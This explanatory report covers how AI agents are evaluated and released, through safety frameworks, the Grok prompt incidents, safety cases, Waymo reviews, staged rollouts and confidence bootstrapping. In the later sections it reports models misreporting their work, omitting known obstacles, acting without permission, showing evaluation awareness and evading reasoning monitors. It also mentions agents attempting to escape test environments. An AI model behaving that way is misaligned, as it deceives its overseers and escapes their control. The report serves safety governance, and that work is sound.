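AI companies' safety frameworks deal mainly with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They therefore focus on changes that might make a model more capable of causing such harm.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the most precise triggers for a new evaluation. The company carried out a full assessment of a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One test was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in training methods. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model. Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no better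 way to measure the effect of many small improvements. The February 2026 rewrite relies on published risk reports and a safety roadmap instead.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version depends more on judgement. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It also extended its reviews to some large internal deployments, where a model might speed up AI research.

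The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models the company plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only its own staff use them. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if the earlier reports no longer apply. Of the three, this comes closest to treating the agent as a configuration. It could cover a new tool, but only if OpenAI decides the tool is significant. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company plans to replace its rules.

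Numerical triggers are easy to check but cover only the quantity being measured. A prompt edit uses no training compute, so it never counts towards a fourfold increase, however much it changes the agent's behaviour. Capability triggers can also miss harmful changes, such as the flattery that came with the GPT-4o update. Calendar triggers do not depend on anyone noticing a change, but faults can persist between scheduled evaluations.

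None of these rules was written with a weekly-updated refund agent in mind, so applying them to its changes takes some interpretation:

| Change | Change plan like the FDA's | EU AI Act, if high-risk | SB 53 | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Needs the planned test, or a review if unplanned and significant | Counts if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Probably doesn't count | Seldom counts |
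| New tool | The same | The same | Depends on the developer's definition | Counts if it adds significant capability |
| Accumulated memory | Needs limits set in advance | Doesn't count if planned and documented | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count by itself |
| New type of task | Needs a review if it changes the intended use | Counts if it changes the intended purpose | Probably doesn't count | Seldom counts |

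The rules behind the last row refer to the purpose that the provider states, but users bring new tasks without asking. Concert tickets are within the purpose of the retailer's agent if the retailer describes it as "customer service", but not if it describes it as "refunds for furniture". A vague description weakens the trigger, so a company that wants fewer reviews has a reason to be vague.

### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

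Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how these triggers would apply to real changes. Its chatbot Grok replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. In May and July 2025, changes to Grok's instructions caused it to publish offensive material. The underlying model had not changed in either case.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone edited the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the edit unauthorised. The company said the edit had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*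 (2025). xAI promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on each change, IT-Online reported.

The July incident was harder to foresee. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in full on the website *Groks instructies*, xAI updated code that runs before a request reaches Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the prompt, and Grok began to echo extremist views from the posts it was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, some of them unprompted. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update.

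xAI then experimented with the added text to find which lines were responsible. It blamed three. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not be afraid of offending people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a hateful thread, xAI concluded, these led Grok to match the hatred instead of refusing. The line about tone looks harmless, and a reviewer who read it alone would probably have approved it. Like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, this was a failure that depended on several instructions working together and on the posts that Grok happened to meet.

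xAI's description of its testing explains part of the gap. Before it connects a new version of the underlying model to Grok, it tests the model by itself and then the complete system, including the prompt and tools, against the kinds of people who use X. The company says that it also follows standard procedures before releasing other changes, but gives no comparable detail about them. The most thorough testing it describes therefore begins with a new model. The July fault had nothing to do with the model, as xAI itself pointed out.

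Triggers based on compute or new capabilities would have missed both changes to Grok. Under SB 53, which did not yet exist, xAI could probably have said that it had not modified its model at all. If Grok had been a high-risk system, both changes would have met the EU's definition of a substantial modification, but this would have been clear mainly after its replies showed that something was wrong.

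A plan like the FDA's would have correctly required a full review of the May edit, because it was a new instruction on a political topic with no planned test. But xAI's rule already required a review, and someone bypassed it. A better list of triggers does not help if an employee can change the live prompt alone.

In July, the engineers apparently did not know that they were changing the prompt. A rule that requires tests for "prompt edits" would not have applied to what looked like an ordinary code update. The trigger has to be a change in the complete instructions that reach the model, or in its tools and permissions. A program can compute a short fingerprint of these and refuse to run any combination that no one has approved. The fingerprint has to exclude variable parts, such as the date and the user's post, or it would change with every request. This check takes little effort, and it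 would have detected the added instructions however they got there.

Publishing the prompts did not serve this purpose. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that one of the blamed lines had never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. He noted that the company updated them by hand, and recommended that it publish new prompts automatically when it deploys them. A list updated by hand can differ from the prompts actually running, as it did in July.

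In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked about the same gap: what tests xAI runs before release, whether it had followed a different process for the May and July updates, and what checks it had actually added after May. These are the right questions because xAI needs stronger enforcement if it bypassed its process, but different triggers for evaluation if the process worked as designed.

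After removing the old instructions, xAI replayed simulations of the posts and threads that had provoked Grok's bad replies. It could not have replayed those exact threads before the update, but X already had other hostile threads. A short replay of recent ones would have been a reasonable and probably fairly quick test for any change to Grok's instructions.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published in December of that year, cites Grok's public use on X as an example of evaluation in real conditions, where the company can observe problems and respond quickly. In July, that approach took most of a day, during which the public saw the replies.

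### Changes that no one planned for

The main objection to change plans is that they cover only the changes someone foresaw. A device maker that retrains one model for one purpose can list next year's changes with some confidence, but an agent's developer may not know what will change next month. The most dangerous changes are also likely to be unexpected, so a plan could add paperwork to safe changes without covering the dangerous ones.

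The usual reply is that a plan does not have to foresee every change, because the ordinary rules apply to any change outside it. Under the FDA's scheme, the manufacturer must then consider whether the change could significantly affect safety. If it could, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation, and if not, it only has to record the change. The plan is therefore a list of exceptions to a cautious default, so leaving a change off the list causes delay rather than making the product less safe. A company policy for AI agents works the other way round if it lists the changes that need testing and lets all others through.

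The reply is sound for changes that someone notices, but it fails for unnoticed ones, such as the July update or a courier's new data format that the agent misreads. The fingerprint check detects the July update but not the new data format, because the agent's configuration stays the same. For changes outside the configuration, the retailer needs a test that runs on a schedule, whether or not anything seems to have changed.

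New abilities are another weak point. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, the model's ability to predict instability requires a review when the manufacturer decides to advertise it. But users of a general agent can use abilities that nobody has advertised. If the refund agent starts negotiating store credit after a model update, customers will find out and ask for it, even though the retailer never listed negotiation as a function. The retailer can limit this by restricting what the tools accept, so that the agent cannot issue credit even if it agrees to.

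A strict default also slows down repairs. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI changed Grok 4's system prompt again a week after the July incident, because the model had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own. If every unplanned edit needed the refund agent's 15-day test, a known fault would continue throughout the test. Exempting all urgent fixes would be risky, because engineers under pressure would soon label many fixes urgent, and a hurried edit is more likely than most to introduce a new fault. The retailer would be safer exempting only changes that remove powers, such as lowering the refund cap or switching the agent off, and requiring at least the planned replay for any new instruction.

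## Release reviews and safety cases

A change plan specifies which tests an update needs, but someone must still decide whether the combined results justify a release. The results may conflict. For example, a new version of the refund agent could make no wrongful payments in thousands of replayed cases, match the reference version on ordinary decisions, and still give in to one persistent fraudster in five. The good results don't make up for the bad one, because most of the replayed cases come from honest customers.

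*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety engineers use safety cases to bring together different kinds of evidence. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but the debate about using them for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is fairly new.

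### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system and use. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to support it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result, and usually also depends on assumptions that the author has not shown to be true. Anthropic says the argument should also be clear enough to check and should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. It expects that a full case for one of its models could run to hundreds of pages.

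The retailer's case can be much shorter. Suppose it wants to claim that next week's agent can grant refunds of up to 50 dollars with an expected loss of less than 70 dollars over the week. With 1,400 tasks, this means wrongful payments on fewer than 1 task in 1,000. The retailer allocates half of that limit to ordinary customers and half to fraudsters:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | After a model update |
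|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary customers get wrongful payments on fewer than 1 task in 2,000 | 6,000 replayed cases without a wrongful payment | The cases resemble next week's, and checkers notice wrongful payments | Invalid until the retailer repeats the replay |
| 2. Fraudsters get them on fewer than 1 task in 2,000 | 60 hostile test conversations, none successful | Fraudsters send at most 1% of tasks and are no more skilful than the testers | Invalid until the retailer repeats the test |
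| 3. No wrongful payment exceeds 50 dollars | Tests of the payment software, which rejects larger sums | The agent cannot pay twice on one order | Stands, but the assumption needs checking |
| 4. The agent cannot disclose stored card details | A list of its permissions | No other tool gives it access to them | Stands |
| 5. Staff can stop a faulty version within a day | A rehearsal | The daily audit reveals the fault | Stands |

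The first two claims limit how often the agent pays wrongly, and the third limits the cost of each payment. The fourth removes the most expensive failure. The fifth limits the damage if one of the others is false.

A new model invalidates the first two claims because their evidence came from the old one. The other three mainly concern software and staff outside the model. If the retailer released the update anyway and the new model approved a refund in every conversation, staff would stop it after about 200 tasks, and the retailer would lose up to 10,000 dollars. The surviving claims therefore limit the loss from a bad release, but they don't justify the release. The assumption behind the third claim needs rechecking, since a more capable model might find a way to issue two refunds on the same order.

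Rewriting the prompt also casts doubt on the first two claims, although some of the old evidence may still apply. Raising the refund cap invalidates the third claim and probably the second.

The retailer cannot rely only on a safety case from its model's developer, because that case would not cover the retailer's refund policy, payment tool or customers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, but it does not extend this proposal to businesses that build products on those models.

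### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has published the most detailed example of a release review for software that changes repeatedly. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies to each release candidate. Much like an agent configuration, a candidate is a specific combination of hardware and software, in a particular vehicle and for a particular service.

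"Absence of unreasonable risk" is a definition of safety from industry and regulatory standards. It accepts that some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards, is unavoidable. Waymo's reviewers have to judge whether the residual risk of a candidate is acceptable, and the twelve criteria fall into four groups according to what they measure:

| What reviewers assess | Criteria |
|---|---|
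| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision rate; improper stops and delays; compliance with road rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations with high injury potential |
| Hazards in the design | System safety analysis; cybersecurity; verification of requirements |
| Known problems | Worst plausible severity of each bug; risks that requirements miss or cover poorly |
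| Operation on the road | Continuous monitoring of the fleet |

To assess collision avoidance, Waymo tests its software in conflicts that other road users start and compares it with a reference, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. To predict the collision rate, it combines real collisions and near misses with simulated ones and compares the result with a human rate at each level of severity. Waymo uses both measures because a car could have a low overall collision rate and still do worse than a human in one rare kind of conflict. Favarò and colleagues say it is a false choice to pick between overall statistics and judgements about single events.

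To assess severe risks, reviewers also consider how often the company still discovers new kinds of dangerous situation, much as the retailer can count the kinds of task that appear only once in its records.

Some criteria concern the company's work rather than the car's driving, such as whether engineers have finished the planned safety analyses and dealt with every bug in scope. Unfinished work is a good reason to distrust a favourable prediction, although finishing an analysis does not make a car safe.

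Each method has an owner who proposes targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides on the release. The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation starts, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

When the criteria conflict, none has priority. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked entire deployments or restricted existing ones. The board combines the results by judgement because Waymo does not think such different risks can yet be combined into a single number. Waymo is probably right, but relying on judgement means that an outsider who knew all twelve results could not predict the decision. It also allows good results to outweigh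 a serious warning, as happened when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The retailer should therefore keep its fixed limits on severe failures and use judgement only for the rest.

### New versions and new cities

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a blog post about the paper, says the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. The evidence includes tests of the candidate and still-relevant records from earlier approved versions. Favarò and colleagues note that how much to rely on each kind of data may depend on how much the car's capabilities have changed, but they give no formula. A major hardware change, such as new sensors, can lead to additional reviews.

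The board also sets conditions when it approves a release. It can exclude denser fog, require a gradual rollout in each city, and cap the number of miles the fleet may drive. It can also divide those miles unevenly between cities, since the same software can carry different risks in each. For example, two cities may both have rain within the permitted range, but one may get more of it.

A cap on miles limits the expected harm even if the failure rate is uncertain. The retailer could likewise cap the number of tasks a new version handles. If that version might make wrongful payments on up to 1% of tasks, a cap of 100 tasks would limit the expected number of wrongful payments to about one.

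Waymo usually introduces a new criterion as background information and may later make it a formal part of the review. It would be sensible for an AI company to do the same with a test for sycophancy or deception when it doesn't yet know what score is acceptable.

The paper leaves out the numerical targets, and the high-severity criterion has a placeholder, ">X%", instead of a figure. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. They point to other Waymo publications that explain how the company sets some of its targets. All the reviewers and decision-makers they describe work for Waymo, including those who provide independent assurance. Outsiders can therefore see what the company examines and study its published analyses of performance on the road, but they cannot check whether a particular release met its targets.

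### Cases that new evidence can overturn

Waymo assesses each release in a readiness review but does not write a completely new safety case for each update. In the safety case, the company argues that its methods and decision process will reliably keep risk at an acceptable level through successive versions. This approach suits software that changes often, but if the process overlooks a kind of failure, every release has the same gap.

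The safety standard UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles and similar products, recommends using safety performance indicators to test a safety case after deployment. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to treat the claim as false or unsupported, even if no one has been harmed.

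The retailer's first claim depends on its checkers noticing wrongful payments. One indicator is the share they catch when wrongful payments are planted among their cases, which the retailer can measure without any customer receiving one. If they catch only 70%, then 6,000 replayed cases without a detected failure support a bound of about 0.07%, not 0.05%, and the claim no longer has enough evidence.

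The retailer can use the daily number of missing-parcel claims as another indicator, to check whether this week's cases resemble the replayed ones. Normally about 10 of the day's 200 tasks are missing-parcel claims. If the claims arrive independently, 20 or more in a day would happen by chance only about once a year. During the courier strike there would be about 40 a day, so the retailer would know on the first day that it could no longer rely on the replay.

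Proposals for dynamic safety cases extend this idea to frontier AI. Software would record which claims depend on which evidence and indicators, then flag the affected claims after a model update or an unexpected measurement. People would still have to decide whether the remaining argument was good enough. In the refund case, the software could flag the first two claims as soon as the model version changed, but a person would have to judge whether an old test still applied.

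Indicators detect only what someone has decided to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that a fixed set of tests cannot anticipate everything a model will do. Indicators also reveal little about very rare failures, because the count normally stays at zero whether or not the claim is true. An indicator that counts disclosures of card details would warn the retailer too late. The retailer needs to count earlier warning signs, such as the agent trying to open a database it has no permission to use.

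### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

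OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the safeguards. OpenAI recommends that developers review training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. A live monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm. The company also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block further progress.

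*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, describes operating procedures that include written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The dissents are written as a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why. This gives a worried employee a reason to raise a concern before anyone can prove it.

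The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't establish when a finished model is ready for users. They are also closer to a list of good practices than to a safety case, because a developer could follow all of them and still need to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. thezvi doubts that even full compliance would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks it would be a large improvement on current practice.

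thezvi also wants developers to count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would make the record much more useful. If an agent tries to escape its test environment 50 times and fails each time, a record of successful escapes would show nothing wrong. The 50 attempts would be strong evidence against a claim that the model has no tendency to escape.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

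On the same day, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

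*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these qualities, and reports that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Jain's statements mention both a comparison with the previous version and an absolute standard. In these reports, Jain gives neither the numerical bar nor GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so outsiders cannot tell which criterion the model failed or by how much.

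OpenAI had published one relevant score for the predecessor. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The improvement is clearly large, but a model with a true failure rate of 3% could still produce no failures in, for example, 100 independent runs.

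OpenAI made a similar point when it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, six days after publication. It warned in the change log that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, signs of evaluation awareness and limits of monitoring. OpenAI also identified which tests it had built after training. A safety case should state such limits from the start, next to the claim they affect.

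OpenAI clearly departed from its handling of GPT-4o in 2025, when it released an update despite its testers' unease, by stopping the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users, according to thezvi. His explanation is consistent with a safety failure, because an agent that hides what it has done is also a poor product.

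### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. The training pause was a separate matter and did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

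thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception".

GPT-6.2 Astra would apparently also have failed a rule requiring a new model to report at least as honestly as its predecessor on every test. OpenAI may have judged that omitting an obstacle is less serious than misreporting an action, or that the difference was small. Either judgment would be defensible, but unless a company publishes a margin or a minimum score, outsiders cannot tell whether it applied its standard consistently or relaxed it.

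According to passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Similar test scores are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of similar behaviour in real use.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, describes OpenAI's current review process. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outside users. At each stage, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During research, when reviewers know less about a model's alignment, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As models gain access to the outside world, the case for releasing them must depend more on evidence that they behave well.

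OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. An internal advisory group "may" review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That wording describes a looser arrangement than Waymo's, where the Safety Board approves each release.

### Bias and independent review

People who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the product. They may look harder for evidence that the product is safe than for evidence that it isn't, and may accept weak assumptions because they know which conclusion their managers expect. The tidy structure of a safety case can then make a poor argument more persuasive. If the retailer announces Monday's release before anyone has written the case, the author has little reason to investigate whether 60 test frauds were realistic.

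David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises an essay in which he says that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Robinson thinks the problem is cultural and wants redundant protections like those at nuclear plants. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's experience makes his complaint worth taking seriously, though decisions to shelve a finished model and pause training show that launching does not always take priority.

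To reduce bias, Waymo has a team separate from the people who run the tests write its safety case, and another internal reviewer then examines it. Favarò and colleagues say this separation also helps to identify "defeaters", which are reasons an argument could fail even if its evidence is accurate. In the refund example, one defeater is that a fraudster might split a 500-dollar claim into ten refunds of 50 dollars. The payment software would pass all its tests, but the cap would not limit the total loss. The retailer should record each defeater in the safety case, with the name of the person responsible for resolving it, so that a later reviewer can check whether it was resolved.

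Outside reviewers have less reason to favour a release, but they depend on the company for access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are fairly specific claims, and evidence could disprove any of them.

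Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The review is also slow compared with the release cycle. GPT-6.2 Astra came only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI may replace the models under review before the assessors finish. Their findings will be most useful if they concern training and monitoring methods that carry over to the next version.

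Independent review does not provide a level of confidence for the whole case. If five claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. To be 95% confident in both of its first two statistical claims, the retailer could test each at 97.5%, which would take about 7,400 clean replays and 72 failed fraud attempts instead of 6,000 and 60. But no similar calculation can establish that real fraudsters are no more skilful than the testers.

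The retailer can still decide in advance what would refute that assumption. If the second claim is true, fraudsters get at most 0.7 wrongful payments a week on average. If the frauds are also independent, three or more would occur in only about 3% of weeks. If the retailer finds three or more in a week, it should withdraw the claim and limit the agent's powers until it has repeated the hostile test with the tricks that worked.

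## Limited release with monitoring and rollback

The retailer's safety case depends on real fraudsters being no more skilful than its testers, and no test before release can confirm that. When tests leave such a question open, a company can limit the agent's customers and powers enough that the company could tolerate a failure. It can then use the results to decide whether to give the agent more of either.

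Before starting, the retailer should work out how much it could lose. A 5% release handles 70 tasks a week. If software caps refunds at 50 dollars and allows one per task, the retailer can lose at most 3,500 dollars a week, even if the agent pays out wrongly every time.

### From watching to acting

Engineers usually begin with shadow mode, in which the new version receives live cases and records what it would do while the current version handles them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulator tests and replay, and before any live trial. Unlike deployment simulation, shadow mode uses current cases, so the effects of a courier strike appear in the results on the day it starts. But customers are still replying to the current version. Fraudsters can't adapt to answers they never see, so the retailer can't use shadow mode to answer its question about them.

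The next step is a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of real cases. For the refund agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the new version does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records decisions on live cases without acting | 1,240 cases on which it is no worse than the current version, within one point |
| Small share | Handles 5% of cases, chosen at random, and staff approve each payment | No severe error in any case, and a successful rehearsal of stopping the agent |
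| Restricted permissions | Handles 25% of cases and pays up to 50 dollars without approval | 300 audited cases without a wrongful payment |
| Wider use | Handles all cases, with the same cap | 2,995 audited cases without a wrongful payment before the cap rises |

Evidence from one stage only partly supports moving to the next. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer systems, recommends promoting an agent based on the authority it has exercised rather than the capability of its model. If staff had to approve every payment in the second stage, the record shows how well the agent and the staff did together. The retailer should therefore count how often staff overruled the agent, because nobody will overrule it in the third stage.

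The agent also has to stay the same during the trial. Lonkar would not let a candidate change itself during a canary release, because the retailer would then be monitoring a different agent from the one that passed its tests. For the refund agent, this means switching off new memory notes or storing them separately until someone has reviewed them.

An agent should be able to lose permissions as well as gain them. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for programming agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent drops a level automatically if regression tests or evidence from real use show that a measurement has crossed its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. This is only a proposal, but automatic demotion is a sensible default because a failing agent would otherwise keep its permissions until people met to decide.

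OpenAI has applied the same idea to training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it said it had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied behaviour and tested safeguards in smaller runs. The smaller runs are useful only to the extent that a larger one does not produce new kinds of behaviour.

### Confidence bootstrapping

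Civil aviation already introduces new aircraft in steps. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, while aircraft of the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. No test programme could show that software will run without failure for that many flights. But a regulator initially needs confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Six months without a failure then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

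Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how fast such an expansion can go. They call the process "confidence bootstrapping" and make these assumptions:

- Every demand has the same chance of a mishap, independently of the others.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes.
- Before operation starts, the assessor can justify a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous faults.

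The assessor doesn't have to state how bad the system would be if it did have faults. Suppose it has completed *T* demands without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will complete another *kT*. The lowest chance compatible with *P* is the minimum, over all values of *x* from 0 to 1, of:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1 + *k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Here *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have completed the first *T* demands. If *x* is close to 1, the faults are so rare that they will probably not matter in the next period either. If *x* is close to 0, the clean record has almost ruled them out. The worst case is in between, where the faults are rare enough to have gone undetected but common enough to cause a mishap soon.

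Bishop and colleagues report how large *P* must be for different expansions:

| Next period, as a multiple of the record so far | *P* needed for 90% confidence in no mishap | *P* needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

A clean record helps most when the expansion is modest. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that a period a hundred times as long as the record will also be clean needs to be about 95% confident before the record begins.

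In the worked example, the developer of a self-driving car wants 90% confidence that each step will pass without an accident. The developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million kilometres, which is low enough to treat as zero over a short trial. The table then allows the next period to be three times as long as the record so far. After one car has driven for a month, three cars may drive for the next month, and nine for the month after that. The fleet will then have completed 13 vehicle-months, which allows another 39, or about 4.3 months for the nine cars.

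The retailer could use the same numbers for a severe failure, such as giving one customer's address to another. If it is 80% confident that the agent will practically never do this, it can begin with 10 tasks a day. After each week without such a failure, it can increase the limit, to 30 a day in the second week, 120 in the third and the full 200 in the fourth.

However, the formula doesn't cover the first week, when the agent has no record. The lowest justified chance of avoiding the failure is then *P*, so the first week carries a risk of up to 20%, twice what the retailer accepts for later weeks. The retailer has to justify that week by showing that it could bear the consequences of a failure. Dividing the release into stages makes it more likely that a faulty agent is handling only a few cases when it fails, but doesn't make the agent less likely to fail eventually.

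The method is also unsuitable for ordinary wrongful payments. Even a good version of the agent, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 13% chance of making at least one wrongful payment in a week of 1,400 tasks. Bishop and colleagues accept that a single mishap destroys the confidence their method has built up. That is reasonable for a failure that should almost never happen, but much too strict for one the retailer has budgeted for.

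Confidence also runs out sooner when the fleet grows steadily. If *k* is 5, a clean year with a fixed fleet supports confidence for five more years. If the fleet instead grows by the same number of cars every month, a clean period supports confidence for only √(*k* + 1) − 1 times its own length, which is about a year and a half after a clean year.

The assumption of an unchanging system is the hardest for an AI agent to satisfy. Bishop and colleagues say that for self-driving cars under rapid development, the model would apply only for short periods between upgrades. If the refund agent were updated weekly, it would never get beyond the 10 tasks a day of its first week. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a developer who could show that an upgrade did not reduce safety might count the earlier record, but they leave the combined calculation to future research. A small early fleet may also be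 unrepresentative, because one car cannot sample every region in which the later fleet will drive. To avoid the same problem, the retailer should choose the agent's 5% of cases at random rather than give it the easy ones.

### How long a failure takes to appear

Limiting an agent's exposure also delays the discovery of its faults. At the retailer's limit of 1 wrongful payment per 1,000 tasks, a full release produces one about every 5 days, but a 5% release produces one about every 100 days. A monitor that catches only half of them doubles the wait for a detected failure:

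| Share of tasks | Tasks a day | Days per wrongful payment | Days per detected one | Days per detected one if the agent fails on 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 25% | 50 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| 5% | 10 | 100 | 200 | 20 |

A week at 5% with no detected wrongful payments is therefore weak evidence that the agent is within the limit. An agent that makes a wrongful payment on 1% of tasks, ten times the limit, has about an even chance of making none in 70 tasks. If the monitor catches half of wrongful payments, the chance that the retailer detects none is about 70%.

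On average, the agent makes two wrongful payments by the time the monitor catches one, whether it handles 5% of the tasks or all of them. A small release mainly reduces the damage done while the retailer reacts. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks and the retailer needs three days to hear of a problem and stop it, the agent would make about six more wrongful payments in that time under a full release, and probably none under a 5% release.

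A small release also allows better monitoring, because staff can't read 200 cases a day closely but can probably read 10. A monitor that catches every failure halves the wait to detect one, compared with a monitor that catches half.

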